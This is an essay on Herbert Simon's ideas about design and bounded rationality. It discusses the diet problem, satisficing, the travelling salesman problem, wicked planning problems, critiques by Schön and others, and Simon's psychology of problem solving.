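When the price reaches 7, the plan changes to ten portions of x only. This meets every constraint, but it supplies 40 units of the first nutrient, more than three times what she needs, and she would eat the same food at every meal. If she refuses to eat it, she had a further requirement that she hadn't written down. Suppose she wants at most six portions of either food. The best plan is then six portions of x and two of y, which costs 32, 2 more than the plan without variety.

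### From "would" to "should"

The answer to the shopper's problem is a "should" statement, since it tells her what to buy. Some logicians have thought that such statements need a logic of their own, because ordinary logic deals with sentences that are true or false, and an order is neither. Simon gives two puzzles that seem to support them. "She has a needle and thread" implies that she has a needle or thread, but someone who says "Give me needle and thread!" may well prefer nothing at all to a needle without thread. Cats are pets and dogs are pets, but "You should keep pets" doesn't seem to imply that you should keep both, and someone who likes a quiet house might rather have neither.

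Simon grants that logicians have built special logics for "should", but he thinks design can do without them, because people who solve optimization problems reason rigorously using only ordinary mathematics. They consider possible worlds, which for the shopper are all the worlds in which the foods have their actual prices and contents and she may buy any amount of each. She then treats her goal as if it were another law of nature, and keeps only the worlds in which she meets her needs at the lowest cost. In the one that remains, she buys two portions of x and four of y. Simon concludes that this is what she should buy, and every step before that conclusion is a statement that is true or false.

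The puzzles disappear if we list the possible worlds and score them. Suppose a tailor scores having a needle and thread at 1, having neither at 0, and having only one at −1. In his best world he has both, so it is true there that he has a needle or thread, but not every world where that is true is acceptable to him. If the shop runs out of thread, the best remaining world is one where he gets nothing. The order to keep pets is puzzling only because it leaves out how the owner would score having a cat and a dog together.

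The last step is doubtful. It is a theorem that the shopper would buy two portions of x and four of y in any world where she meets her needs as cheaply as possible. To conclude that she should buy them, we must also assume that she should meet her needs as cheaply as possible, and the mathematics doesn't prove that. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to eat as little y as possible should buy ten portions of x at the original prices. Simon can accept this, given his view of "is" and "ought", because his method only derives what to do from a goal that somebody has already supplied. The comparison with natural laws is a little misleading, though, because the shopper can't break a law of nature but can buy food that doesn't meet her needs as cheaply as possible.

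A goal that nobody can meet is a harder case for Simon. If the shopper has only 12 to spend, no possible world satisfies all her constraints, so asking what she buys in such a world has no answer. She should presumably still eat something. Special logics of obligation try to handle such cases, in which a person has to do the next best thing after failing in a duty. An optimizer can get an answer by turning a constraint into a penalty, so that each missing unit of a nutrient lowers the score. But then someone has to decide how bad each shortage is, which is another question about values. Simon's claim that a special logic is unnecessary is therefore convincing mainly for problems that are already well formulated.

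### Seventy-seven foods

The economist George Stigler published a version of the problem with real data in 1945. He used 77 foods, with prices collected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and nine minimum requirements based on a National Research Council report. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* reproduces his figures, including daily minimums of 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 12 milligrams of iron.

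Stigler complained that "there does not appear to be any direct method" of finding the cheapest diet. He shortened the list of foods by removing any that was worse value in every respect than a mixture of others. For example, a dollar's worth of dried navy beans had more calories, protein and five other nutrients than a dollar's worth of sirloin steak. Neither had any vitamin C, and the steak's only advantage was a trace of vitamin A. If one cent of the bean money is spent on spinach, the mixture beats the steak on all nine counts, so steak can't be part of the cheapest diet. Stigler cut the list to nine foods this way and tried a few of the 510 possible combinations. The best diet he found consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, and cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

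In 1947 George Dantzig (1914–2005), a mathematician working for the US Air Force, invented the direct method that Stigler had lacked, the simplex method. It starts at one corner of the region of adequate diets and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until no neighbouring corner is cheaper. In the two-food problem, it might start with ten portions of x, which cost 30, and move to the mixed diet, which costs 14. It would stop there because the other neighbour costs 24, and in a linear problem a corner with no cheaper neighbour is the cheapest point in the region.

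Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the method on Stigler's figures that autumn. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Dantzig's recollection that nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 man-days for the calculation. They found a minimum of $39.69, only 24 cents below Stigler's figure. The exact answer replaced his evaporated milk with a little beef liver.

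At the prices in Stigler's table, the cheapest diet contains about 380 pounds of dried beans a year, or more than a pound a day, along with 300 pounds of flour. It supplies about 60 milligrams of iron a day, five times the minimum, because Stigler set no upper limits. The diet is monotonous partly because of the mathematics. A linear problem with nine requirements always has a cheapest diet with at most nine foods, however many the shop sells.

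Stigler knew that his calculation left out taste, variety and the prestige of foods. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", and noted that professional dietitians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for these things. He also doubted his parameters, since one variety of apple had four times as much vitamin C as another and the nutritional standards were very tentative. But he thought it useful to separate physical needs from cultural ones. The comparison with the dietitians' diets supports him, because the difference in cost puts a price on everything people want from food besides nutrients.

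The choice of constraints can have large consequences. According to Conversable Economist, the official US poverty line began in the 1960s as three times the cost of a cheap but adequate diet, because the average family spent a third of its income on food. A line based on Stigler's diet would have counted far fewer people as poor.

### Dantzig's vinegar

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. His doctor told him to lose weight, so he decided to use a computer to plan his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and, since he didn't care about the cost, tried to maximize how full he would feel, which he measured by the weight of each food minus its water. His wife, Anne, agreed to cook whatever meals it produced.

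According to Dantzig's 1990 essay, the first answer was a slightly odd but conceivable dinner plus 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat it out, and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one, since most people had the sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes. The next day's diet included two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, two pounds of molasses replaced it. Anne, who had found some good ideas in the menus, then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

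Dantzig told the story differently in Lustig's interview *George Dantzig*, where the vinegar comes to "a couple of gallons" and the limit on bouillon cubes is two. The smaller amount of vinegar is easier to believe, because ordinary vinegar has several hundred calories a gallon and a limit of 1,500 calories would have allowed only a few gallons. To reach 500 gallons, his data must also have given vinegar no more than three calories a gallon. That is possible in a table that listed vinegar as having no water, but the 500-gallon figure may also have grown over the years.

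The failures had different causes. The vinegar came from a false environmental parameter, and correcting that one number would have removed it. The bouillon came from a missing constraint. Nutritionists had written their standards for people, who would stop eating long before the salt hurt them, and the program included no such limit. Dantzig also made the problem harder by limiting one food at a time. A limit on salt would have ruled out excessive amounts of bouillon and every other salty food at once, whereas his limit on bran still allowed a diet heavy in molasses, which apparently had similar nutrients. People who write reward functions for AI systems face the same difficulty.

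Dantzig claimed that his limit on bouillon was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The problem was easy to fix because he could see at once that the answer was absurd. If the diet had contained only somewhat too much salt, he might have used it without noticing the error.

### Good enough

Anne Dantzig looked for a diet that was good enough rather than the best possible one, and she took into account things that her husband's model left out. This is satisficing, which people resort to when they can't find the best option with the means available. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes two ways to cope when the real problem is too hard to solve exactly. A decision maker can simplify the problem until an exact answer is computable, or keep more of the real world in the model and settle for a satisfactory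 answer. Simon thinks neither is better in general.

Simon had helped to develop a method of the first kind in 1960, for companies that have to plan production without knowing future sales. He and his colleagues assumed that the costs were quadratic, so that an error twice as large costs four times as much. This makes the calculation much easier, because the best plan depends only on average expected sales and not on how widely they might vary. For example, if sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, a company with quadratic costs should make 100.

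But suppose that in reality each unit left over costs $1 and each unit short costs $9. The best plan is then to make 150 units, which costs $50 on average, while making 100 costs $250. The exact answer to the simplified problem can therefore be a poor answer to the real one, depending on how unequal the real costs are. Simon acknowledges that such a solution is optimal only in the simplified world and at best satisfactory in the real one.

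Satisficing avoids this problem, but the designer never knows how much better the result could have been. Its great advantage is that it shortens the search. In the book, Simon compares it to looking through a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with. If one needle in fifty is sharp enough, the search will take about fifty needles on average, whether the stack contains a thousand or a million. Finding the sharpest needle would mean looking at all of them. A designer can therefore satisfice even when nobody can list all the possible designs.

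Stigler, who had worked on the diet problem, proposed a rival account of search in 1961. He argued that a used-car buyer keeps looking until the expected benefit of seeing one more car no longer exceeds the cost, so stopping early is itself a kind of optimizing. Simon had already shown in 1956 that one can treat selling a house this way. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting for each new offer costs $2,000. The seller does best to accept the first offer of at least $280,000, and an observer couldn't tell this from satisficing.

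Simon replies that to work out the $280,000 figure she needs to know the spread of offers and the cost of waiting, which people often can't estimate in real decisions. A satisficer starts with an aspiration, say $295,000, and lowers it if the offers are disappointing or raises it if they are good. Simon concedes that in the long run this might lead to the same choices as Stigler's rule. The two theories are therefore hard to tell apart when someone makes the same kind of decision many times in stable surroundings. The difference still matters to a designer, because only satisficing gives people a procedure they can follow without knowing the spread of offers or the cost of waiting.

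Sometimes even the effect of actions on goals is unknown. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon found two officials who agreed about the aims of the city's playgrounds but argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play leaders. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody knew how either kind of spending affected the result. The public works official saw a playground as a green space, while the recreation official saw it as a place where adults could guide children's play. Each pursued the part of the goal he could see.

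### Fifty cities

In the book, Simon's example of a problem too hard to optimize is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One could in principle compare every round trip, but their number grows enormously as cities are added, reaching about 3 × 10⁶² for fifty cities. Simon wrote that no known algorithm could solve the problem with a tolerable amount of computing for "say, fifty cities", and the sentence remained in the 1996 edition.

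This was wrong even in 1969. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, found the shortest road tour of 49 cities, one in each of the 48 states of the time plus Washington, D.C. *Newsweek*, as quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Road Trips*, reported that the calculation took only a few weeks by hand. The team first left out seven cities between Washington and Boston, including New York and Philadelphia. The best tour of the other 42 went directly from Washington to Boston. Since the seven lay along the shortest road between those two, adding them to the tour there gave the shortest tour of all 49. Simon knew of Dantzig's work. Both took part in a conference on linear programming in 1949, and Simon's Nobel lecture names Dantzig as a pioneer of the method.

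The 1954 method avoids checking every route by proving that no tour can be shorter than a certain length, much as we proved that no adequate diet could cost less than 14. It gives each road between two cities a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the salesman uses it. The values at each city must add up to two, since he arrives once and leaves once. Linear programming then finds the values with the smallest total length. The result may not be a tour. For example, if six cities lie in two distant groups of three, it will be two separate triangles. But every tour also satisfies the rule, so none can be shorter than this total. The method then adds a rule that the values of the roads between the two groups must total at least two, which excludes the triangles but no tour. More rules of this kind raise the minimum, and when it reaches the length of a known tour, that tour must be the shortest.

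Later researchers refined the method and began using computers. By 1998, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues had reported a solution for 13,509 cities in *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*. The largest solved case, computed in 2005 and 2006, is a tour of 85,900 points from a computer-chip application, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

Simon was right that no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every possible set of cities. A recent case also supports his larger point that insisting on the best solution can take far more computation than accepting a good one. In 2025 researchers found the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, the largest problem yet solved with real roads. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how Keld Helsgaun, an expert in finding good tours quickly, received the data in December 2024.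 Within an hour he had a tour less than 0.1 percent longer than the shortest possible. The next day he found the shortest tour, but he couldn't yet know that it was. The whole project took three months and roughly 44 years of processor time, mostly to prove that no shorter tour existed.

Nobody has proved that the shortest known tour of the world's towns and villages is the shortest possible. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and the University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* reports that Yuichi Nagata shortened it by 44 metres in October 2025. The distances treat the Earth as a perfect sphere. The real Earth is about 0.3 percent wider at the equator than from pole to pole, which changes the length of the route by far more than 44 metres, so Nagata's tour may not actually be shorter than the previous one.

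## Public planning: when goals and clients are not fixed

Governments often begin a design before anyone has agreed what it is for, and the work itself changes what people want, whereas a salesman who asks for the shortest tour of fifty cities still wants it when the calculation is finished. Simon discusses the problems governments face in chapter 6, on social planning. He starts from the common complaint that if we can go to the Moon, we should be able to create a humane society or a peaceful world. He answers that the only difficulty in going to the Moon was technical. A single organization, NASA, had a single goal, a great deal of money and very little opposition, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded.

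Simon contrasts this with the US Constitution. Its framers had no such clear test of success, and he thinks they did well partly because they set modest goals. They accepted people's selfishness as a design constraint and did not count on new institutions to produce a new kind of person.

### What was the Marshall Plan agency for?

In 1948 the United States set up the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) to run the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to western Europe. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014), the agency had explicit economic objectives and implicit psychological and political ones. Simon helped organize the ECA and found that its staff disagreed about what their job was.

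Some of them thought the agency's job was to screen goods. European governments would send lists of the wheat, coal and machinery they wanted, and experts in Washington would check each item. This required separate divisions for grain, fuel and steel. Others thought the job was to close a gap in trade, because western Europe was buying far more from the United States than it could pay for. This required economists who studied whole countries, and few experts on particular goods such as tractors. Still others mainly wanted the Europeans to plan their recovery together, which required a strong office in Europe to negotiate with them. So when they disagreed about how to organize the agency, they were also disagreeing about its goal.

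Simon concluded that the agency needed a conception of its task that everybody could understand and act on more than it needed the correct one. This is a participant's judgement, and it is hard to test, because nobody ran the agency any other way. The choice may also have been less stark than it looked from inside, since most of the rival conceptions seem to have found a place in the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* describes an agency that paid for food, fuel and machinery, put money into particular projects, gave technical advice and offered guarantees to private investors. A separate European organization helped ensure that the countries kept their joint promises on trade and production.

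### Faster printers

A conception that everybody shares can still be wrong. During crises, cables reached the US State Department faster than its teleprinters could print them, so the department decided to replace the teleprinters with much faster printers. According to Simon, nobody considered whether the officials who received the cables could read them any faster.

Suppose 300 cables arrive every hour, the old machines can print 100, and the officials can read 50. Each hour, another 200 cables wait to be printed and another 50 pile up on the desks. With printers that keep up, all 250 pile up on the desks, and the officials still read only 50. They may even be worse off, because an urgent cable is harder to find. The new printers meet the goal of printing cables, but the department needed a system for acting on cables, and that system's inner environment included the officials who read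 them.

Simon argues that a design suited to a world short of information may be exactly wrong for one short of attention. He thinks early management information systems in large companies failed for the same reason. Their designers sent managers more reports, when managers needed protection from irrelevant ones. He recommends systems that filter information rather than merely deliver it. But whoever designs a filter has to decide what is important, and readers can't easily notice its mistakes because they never see what it left out.

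### Who is the client?

In the traditional picture of a profession, an architect works for whoever orders the house and a doctor works for the patient, so neither has to ask whose goals to serve. Simon remarks that this arrangement suits bounded rationality very well, because it keeps the goals few and clear. It becomes harder to sustain as professionals learn more about the remote effects of their work. For example, an antibiotic may help a doctor's patient but also help resistant bacteria spread to other people.

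Simon rejects the idea that the real client is society as a whole, because it leaves professionals to set society's goals themselves when people's interests conflict. He wants public institutions to share in that work. Rittel and Webber (1973) had already made a stronger argument in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, that a diverse society has no single "public welfare" for an expert to serve. They add that replacing the judgement of competing political groups with an expert's might make the reasons more explicit, but wouldn't necessarily make the outcome better.

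Simon adds that the people affected by a plan are also designers, who will use it for their own purposes. He compares social planning to a game in which the planners make a move and everybody else then responds. If a city widens a road to relieve congestion, some people who used to take the train will start to drive, and the congestion may come back. John Harrison didn't face this problem, because the Atlantic's waves, though rough, didn't change in response to his watch.

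Planners can involve the people who will respond to a plan earlier in the process. Simon already suggested in the first edition of the book that city planning might be a valuable creative activity for many members of a community, if someone were clever enough to organize it. He did not explain how to settle disagreements among the participants.

### Designing without final goals

Simon also thought planners could do without final goals. He compared a long project to painting in oils, where each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas and the new pattern gives the painter ideas about what to do next. On this view, a goal's function is to motivate activity "which in turn will generate new goals".

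Simon had watched this happen in Pittsburgh, where he lived. After the Second World War, the city began to rebuild its centre, the Golden Triangle. Architects disagreed about whether the result looked good, but Simon thinks its main effect was to show that an attractive and workable city centre was possible there. Much more building followed, which changed the city and its inhabitants' attitudes. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the later stages matched the original plan, because each stage created a new situation to design from.

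A planner without final goals still needs a way to choose between plans. Simon says that our so-called final goals are criteria for choosing the starting conditions we leave to our successors. He suggests leaving them as many options as possible, which means avoiding commitments they can't undo. He would also leave them more knowledge and a greater capacity for experience.

By that standard, Pittsburgh is an awkward example. In the 1950s, the city's renewal also demolished most of the Lower Hill, a largely Black neighbourhood beside the centre, and displaced about 8,000 people. Later planners couldn't undo that. If planners judge each stage only by the activity it leads to, they can count almost anything as a success, because some activity always follows. Simon's advice to preserve options constrains planners only if they ask whose options they are preserving.

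### "Wicked" problems

Rittel was Professor of the Science of Design at Berkeley, and Webber was a professor of city planning. They doubted that planners could properly define even their first goal. They called planning problems "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant rather than morally bad. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, where the task is clear and so is whether it has been solved.

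Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, starting with the lack of any definitive formulation. Poverty might come from a weak economy, a shortage of skills or poor health. If it comes from a shortage of skills, the problem lies partly in the schools, and planners then have to find what is wrong with them. Planners choose a remedy when they settle on a diagnosis, so they can't finish understanding the problem before starting to solve it.

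The facts may not show which diagnosis is right. Suppose a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the following years arrests rise, but so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Critics will say the plan failed. Its supporters can point to the arrests, or reply that crime would have risen even more without the new officers, that an influx of criminals made the city an exception, or that it is too soon to tell. The city can't find out what would have happened in those years with fewer police.

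Rittel and Webber say that choosing the possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance is the wicked part of the work, and very likely more essential than the search that follows. Stigler's diet problem supports this, because leaving out taste and variety mattered far more than narrowly missing the minimum cost.

Several of the other properties concern what happens after the decision. A planner can't build a motorway just to see how it works, because building one costs a great deal and permanently changes people's lives. Its consequences continue for decades, so no test of it is final. Experience elsewhere is an unreliable guide, since a subway that suits San Francisco may not suit a similar city whose residents commute differently. Planners are also liable for what their mistakes do to people, whereas scientists do not blame a colleague for a hypothesis that turns out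 to be false.

Rittel and Webber agree with Simon that such work ends in satisficing. A planner could always try to do better, so he stops when he runs out of time, money or patience, and calls the result good enough. But they are warier than Simon of proceeding step by step, because a small improvement can make a larger one harder. For example, computerizing an office's procedures may save money but make those procedures more expensive to change.

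### A house and a battleship

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) answers part of Rittel and Webber's argument, though it does not mention them. In Simon's account, a well-structured problem has features such as a definite test for a solution and a complete description of the possible moves, and an ill-structured problem lacks some of these. He argued that computer programs would not need entirely new kinds of process to deal with ill-structured problems.

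He first shows that the standard examples of well-structured problems are less well structured than they seem. The best move in chess is exactly defined, but nobody can compute it in practice, so a player has to estimate roughly how good each position is and think again after every reply. Chess is therefore well structured during a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

Simon then describes an architect who wants to design an original house. The client has given a number of rooms and a budget, which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The architect doesn't need to list every possible design in advance, which would be hopeless when the possible materials include marble, plexiglass, camel hides and ice. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure brings to mind a roof and utilities, and the utilities bring to mind a heating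 system. Designing the heating system is quite a well-defined problem. If the house has to stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, the system must replace the heat that escapes at a difference of 75 degrees.

The architect thus adds structure during the work, drawing on memory, reference books and specialists. Simon found the same pattern in Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords first described in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Naval constructors then drew an approximate hull, engineers placed the machinery, ordnance experts placed the guns, and so on through some fourteen departments. Towards the end, the departments usually found that their requirements overlapped, and a conference decided which compromises would do the least harm.

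Simon admits that working this way has drawbacks. A decision about one part can undo an earlier decision about another, and without anybody noticing, the finished design may break a requirement that it once met. The order of the steps also affects the result. An architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

The paper responds well to the claim that describing a wicked problem would require an inventory of every conceivable solution, but it deals less well with politics. The navy's departments competed for space, but they all wanted a battleship, and a board could make the final decision. By contrast, people who disagree about whether to build a motorway at all are not missing information that an expert could recall. Methods for structuring problems can still help them, such as the systematic procedures that Dunn presents in *Problem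 Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* for structuring and solving wicked policy problems. At best, such procedures can show people that they are working on different problems, but the people still have to choose one.

### Shawls and melodies

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Schön argued that a professional's main task is often to set the problem, by deciding what to pay attention to and what would count as an improvement. He developed this into a detailed objection to Simon in *The Design Process* (1990), where he argued that Simon takes the structure of a problem as given, ignores much of what designers learn as they work, and treats design as happening in one person's mind when it is usually a dialogue.

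Schön mainly criticizes the diet problem, in which the effects of foods simply add up. In most real designs, he says, changing one element changes what the others do, just as one new note can alter a whole melody. His medical example is a patient with fluid in the lungs, who may need both a diuretic and the heart drug digitalis. Diuretics can lower potassium in the blood, which makes digitalis more dangerous, so the doctor has to judge the treatment as a whole. Even diets aren't perfectly additive, since vitamin C helps the body absorb the iron in beans.

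This is also a problem for near-decomposability. Simon's architect can treat the heating as a separate task only if it weakly affects the rest of the house. If the heating pipes determine where the walls go, solving one part at a time may lead to a poor design or a long series of repairs.

Schön's other main example comes from the architect Christopher Alexander. Slovak peasants made beautiful shawls until the early twentieth century, when bright aniline dyes became available and the shawls turned crude. Alexander concluded that the makers had never been especially good at inventing patterns, but could recognize a bad shawl and avoid repeating it. Over generations, these small corrections had produced good shawls. Schön replies that even this takes considerable skill. A new colour changes the look of the whole shawl, so the maker has to judge her next change against a different pattern. She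 decides what to try using what she learned from earlier changes.

Schön's shawlmaker closely resembles Simon's oil painter, and Schön and Simon disagree less about what designers do than about how to explain it. The architect in Simon's 1973 paper keeps adding new constraints and goals when something in the design brings them to mind, which largely answers the charge that Simon takes the problem as given. But Simon explains this as recalling things from memory or looking them up, and says much less about how a designer arrives at a pattern that nobody has seen before.

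The French management scholar Armand Hatchuel made a related criticism in 2001, in a paper where he called Simon's programme unfinished. He compares friends who want to see a good film with friends who want to have a party. The first group can find out what is showing and choose. They may have to satisfice, but they know what a film is. The second group has no list of parties to choose from, and may end up with a treasure hunt on a boat, which none of them would have called a party at the start. Hatchuel argues that design, unlike a search among known options, expands the concepts it starts with. Simon could reply that his architect's options also grow and that his planners' goals change, but neither reply covers a change in what the words of the brief mean.

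### Do designers think differently?

In 1992 the cognitive scientists Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli compared designers with people solving puzzles, using records of both groups thinking aloud. The designers worked on tasks in architecture, mechanical engineering and instructional design. The puzzles included sums in which letters stood for digits. The designers spent much more of their time than the puzzle solvers working out what the problem was, and sometimes changed it to suit a solution they had in mind. They divided their designs into parts but kept returning to the connections between those parts. They also had to decide for themselves when to stop, whereas a puzzle solver stops when the sum is solved.

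These findings support Schön's description of design, but Goel and Pirolli explained them in Simon's terms. They attributed the differences to the limits of the human mind and to the task environment, the part of the surroundings that matters for attaining the goal. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reached a similar position after reviewing more than forty years of research. He supported Simon's claim that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but found that they apply differently as problems become more ill structured. Neither work tests Rittel and Webber's political argument, because a designer thinking aloud for a researcher does not have to answer to the people a plan would affect.

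Huppatz thinks that Simon left such people out for historical reasons. He traces Simon's science of design to Cold War systems analysis, particularly at the RAND Corporation, where Simon was a consultant. He argues that this science represses judgement, intuition, experience and social interaction, and that this has harmed design research ever since.

The history explains Simon's fondness for optimization better than it explains his central idea. He had observed the limits of rationality in Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s and wrote about them in *Administrative Behavior*, years before he worked for RAND. He also didn't entirely ignore experience and intuition, since the architect he described in 1973 relies on recognizing familiar features and recalling what they require. Huppatz's criticism fits the fifth chapter of the book, where the shopper in the diet problem doesn't have to reach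 agreement with anyone. It fits the sixth chapter less well, because there the staff of the ECA argue about what they are doing and citizens respond to their planners. But Simon doesn't offer those citizens a decision procedure comparable to the methods he offers the shopper.

### Whose goal is it?

If makers, clients and the public want different things, it isn't obvious whose purpose counts as the artifact's goal. The philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers describe technical artifacts as having a "dual nature". They are physical objects, but they also have functions, which depend on the intentions of the people who make and use them as well as on their structure. Nobody could learn from a screwdriver's steel alone that it is for turning screws, but intentions aren't enough either, because the material has to be hard enough to turn them.

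Simon lists the goal alongside the two environments without saying whose goal it is. This rarely matters for a sundial, but the same block of public housing may be a home to its tenants and a way of clearing slums to the city council. Its goal can therefore change while the building and its physical surroundings stay the same. A designer who inspects only those won't discover that the housing has begun to fail.

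The question of whose goal to use also arises in information systems, the study of how organizations use computers. Researchers in this field have turned Simon's idea into a research method called design science. Hevner, March and colleagues set out its rules in *Design Science in Information Systems Research* (2004). A researcher chooses a problem that matters to some organization and builds an artifact to deal with it, such as a program, a model or a procedure, then tests it, perhaps by experiment, simulation or use in a real company. Unlike ordinary software development, the work must also add to general knowledge. Following Simon, Hevner and colleagues treat design as a search for a satisfactory solution.

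Testing can show that a design is bad, but researchers still need to know what the design is supposed to do. Hevner and colleagues discuss the example of a system by Markus, Majchrzak and Gasser for people redesigning organizations. Its developers couldn't predict who would use it or what those users would already know, so they kept revising the software as they learned how people worked with it. They could do this because a program is much easier to change than a motorway.

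## Ants, puzzle solvers and market traders: how much behaviour comes from the surroundings

Simon thought that human behaviour is complicated mostly because our surroundings are. He opens his third chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, with an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It goes round a pebble, climbs a small dune at an angle and stops to meet another ant. A drawing of its path would be jagged and hard to describe. Someone who saw only the drawing might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or of a boat sailing upwind among islands.

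The ant knows roughly where its home is, but it can't see far ahead, so it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concludes that the complexity of its path is in the surface of the beach, and that another small creature with a home in the same place might take much the same route. He hypothesises that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that its behaviour looks complex largely because its surroundings are. An ant's cells are extremely complicated, but he thinks this hardly affects its route. One could test the hypothesis by writing down a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely, and seeing whether they produce paths like a real ant's.

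Simon then makes the same claim about human beings, with two qualifications. He limits it to thinking, though he believes it holds for the whole person, "glands and viscera" included. He also makes a large concession by counting the information in a person's memory, and so everything the person has learned, as part of the surroundings to which they adapt.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Simon's main example is a puzzle from a family that the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had used in research. Each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the other digits so that the sum is correct:

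      DONALD
    + GERALD
    --------
      ROBERT

There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign ten digits to ten letters, and 9!, or 362,880, if we are given the value of D. Simon says a program that took a tenth of a second over each assignment would get through the full list in about ten hours. It would actually take about a hundred hours, or ten with D given, but the error doesn't affect his argument. Even with D given, a person who took a minute over each assignment would need about three years of forty-hour weeks. People do solve the puzzle, so they must work in some other way.

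They can save a lot of work by checking for contradictions as they go. In the rightmost column, D + D is 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. If L is 1, then R must be 3, because R is the last digit of L + L + 1. But R must be greater than 5 because of the leftmost column, so they can reject every assignment in which L is 1 without completing any. Continuing like this produces a search tree of 68 branches, and Simon thinks ten minutes with pencil and paper should be enough.

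Almost no search remains if the solver starts with the columns that leave the least choice:

1. D is 5, so T is 0 and a 1 carries.
2. R is the last digit of L + L + 1, so it is odd. It is also greater than 5, so it must be 7 or 9.
3. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. This can happen only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 carries in. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7.
4. In the third column from the right, A + A gives a number ending in 9. Twice A is even, so a 1 must carry in, and A is 4.
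5. That 1 comes from L + L + 1, which must therefore be 17 rather than 7. So L is 8.
6. The column with O and E sends a 1 to the leftmost column, where 5 + G + 1 is 7. So G is 1.
7. The digits 2, 3 and 6 are left for N, B and O. Since N + 7 is B + 10, N is three more than B. So N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Simon leaves the last three letters to trial and error, but the final step shows that no trial and error is needed. He notes that the method saves less work on some other puzzles, such as CROSS + ROADS = DANGER.

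Simon stresses that once a solver has chosen a method, the course of the search depends only on the puzzle. An observer could work out which method the solver was using, and might learn something about the solver's memory from any mistakes, but would learn nothing specific about the solver's neurons. However, the solver has to supply the method, and the three searches above were very different even though the puzzle was the same. In experiments, people used the whole range of methods, and those with more mathematical experience used more sophisticated ones. Simon regards these methods as learned, so he thinks we can learn more from them about the society a person grew up in than about human biology.

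### How much a mind can hold

Simon found that, apart from the choice of method, the only human characteristic that showed up strongly in these puzzles was the small size of short-term memory. Solvers forgot which digits they had tried and which of their conclusions rested on guesses. He argues that the same few limits appear in tasks as different as playing chess and memorizing nonsense.

One of these limits is the time it takes to fix something in long-term memory. In the nineteenth century the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and recorded how long he took. Simon calculates that Ebbinghaus needed about ten to twelve seconds per syllable. American college students in the 1930s needed about ten to fifteen seconds. When experimenters showed the syllables twice as fast, the students needed twice as many repetitions, so the total time hardly changed.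 Psychologists had mostly missed this because they reported the number of repetitions instead of the time.

People learn familiar material faster, so Simon measures material in "chunks", the largest units that the learner already knows. "CAT" is one chunk, while "QUV" is three. He estimates that fixing a chunk in memory takes about eight seconds. At that rate, a syllable like "QUV" would take 24 seconds, about twice as long as most of the experiments found. Simon claims only that the time per chunk is constant to within a factor of about two.

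The other main limit is how much we can hold in memory for immediate use. People can usually repeat about seven digits straight after hearing them, but if they have to do almost anything else first, they remember only about two.

Simon used these limits to predict how people would do in experiments with cards that vary in features such as shape, colour and size. The experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "yellow", and says after each guess whether a card fits it. With eight features of two values each, there are sixteen possible simple rules. If every card rules out half of those that remain, four cards are enough. People usually needed far more, but they had only about four seconds per card and no paper. Simon predicted, without having run the experiment, that people who knew the efficient method could use it without paper if they had twenty or thirty seconds per card.

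By 1996 Simon had revised some of the figures. He described the limit of seven as the amount a person can rehearse in about two seconds, which is about seven short words. He also reported growing evidence that only new entries in memory take eight seconds, while an expert can add details to a familiar pattern in a second or two. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments in which people couldn't rehearse or regroup the material, and concluded that they could hold about four chunks. The eight seconds can't be constant either, because learning time depends on how repetitions are spaced. Ebbinghaus had already found that 38 repetitions spread over three days helped him as much as 68 on a single day.

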